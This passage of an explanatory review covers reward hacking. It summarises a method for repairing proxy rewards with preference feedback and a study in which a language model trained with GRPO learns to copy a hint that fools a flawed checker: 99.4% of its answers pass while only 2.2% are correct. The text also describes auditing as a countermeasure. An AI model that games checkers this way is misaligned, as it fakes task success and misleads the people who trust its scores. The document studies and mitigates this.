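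Another option is to correct the proxy where it goes wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to each transition's reward. They train a policy on the current proxy, pair its episodes with those of a reference policy, and collect judgments of which episode in each pair is better. They then fit the correction to these judgments and repeat the process.

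Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method favours small, targeted ones. If the original proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the correction should be close to zero on both episodes. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the correction should be close to zero on the better episode, so that most of the change applies to the worse one. This is because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewarding bad behaviour too much, not from rewarding good behaviour too little.

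Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the same three simulators and grid world against four alternatives that learned or repaired a reward from comparisons, running each one nine times. In every task except traffic control, the method significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round of training. No alternative significantly outperformed it in any task once the comparisons had begun. A random reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, so the reference seems to serve mainly as a contrast.

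The experiments simulated people's answers from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model. Performance in the grid world fell when the noise in these answers doubled, which turns a judgement that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time. The method also failed there when it started from a random reward function instead of a reasonable proxy. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so that reward still contained some exploitable errors.

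Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a smaller test with a fixed horizon and no discounting. They generated three random problems with six states, three actions and four steps, and added a bonus to three of the 18 rewards in each. The policies that were best under the altered rewards ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true value among all 729 deterministic stationary policies. The researchers chose the bonuses to produce a bad result, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens, but it shows that a few wrong rewards can make a poor policy rank first, even over four steps.

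They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true value is at least that of the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers that judge each episode by how much its actions lose compared with optimal ones. Under these conditions, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to those two policies. This is much weaker than a guarantee for all policies, but it covers the comparison needed to decide whether to replace the reference policy.

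### Errors in automatic checkers

The automatic checkers, or verifiers, that score a language model's answers as 1 or 0 during training are proxies too. Some wrong answers pass, such as code that works on the available tests but fails on other inputs.

For a single prompt, such a checker causes no inversions if the model always gives the same answer, but it can if the model chooses answers at random, as language models do. The true reward ranks a correct answer above both kinds of wrong answer, and the checker ranks both kinds of passing answer above a failing one, so they never rank two individual answers in opposite orders. But a model that is right half the time and otherwise fails has a checker score of 0.5, while a model that always gives a wrong answer that passes has a score of 1.

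Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced such an inversion by training a model. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first taught a language model with half a billion parameters to give 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that pass and 40% failing answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On new prompts, 99.4% of the trained model's answers passed and 2.2% were correct.

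Their analysis identifies two causes. First, wrong answers that pass contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they reinforce themselves. Second, the same parameters produce all the answers, so a change that makes correct answers more likely than failing ones can also make wrong answers that pass more likely than correct ones. The second effect can also work in the opposite direction and limit the wrong answers that pass.

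The starting point therefore matters, which supports the objection that an inversion alone doesn't predict the outcome of training. In a simpler simulated problem, Moya and colleagues varied the share of errors among the answers that initially passed. When the share was 10%, correctness improved throughout the recorded training. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

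The checker's records can't reveal the problem, because they would look exactly the same if every passing answer were correct. Moya and colleagues therefore audit a sample of the passing answers to find out whether they are correct. Their correction lowers the probability of the errors found, but omits the part of that adjustment that would slow the growth in passing answers. The digit model reached 97.2% correctness with every passing answer audited and 95.2% with only a quarter audited.

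The researchers built the task around an obvious shortcut and taught the model to use it beforehand, so these figures don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. A partial audit was also unusually informative because the errors were all of one kind, and learning that one copied hint is wrong discourages copying in general. If a checker has many unrelated flaws, auditing a quarter of the answers could miss the rare ones, and training could keep reinforcing them.
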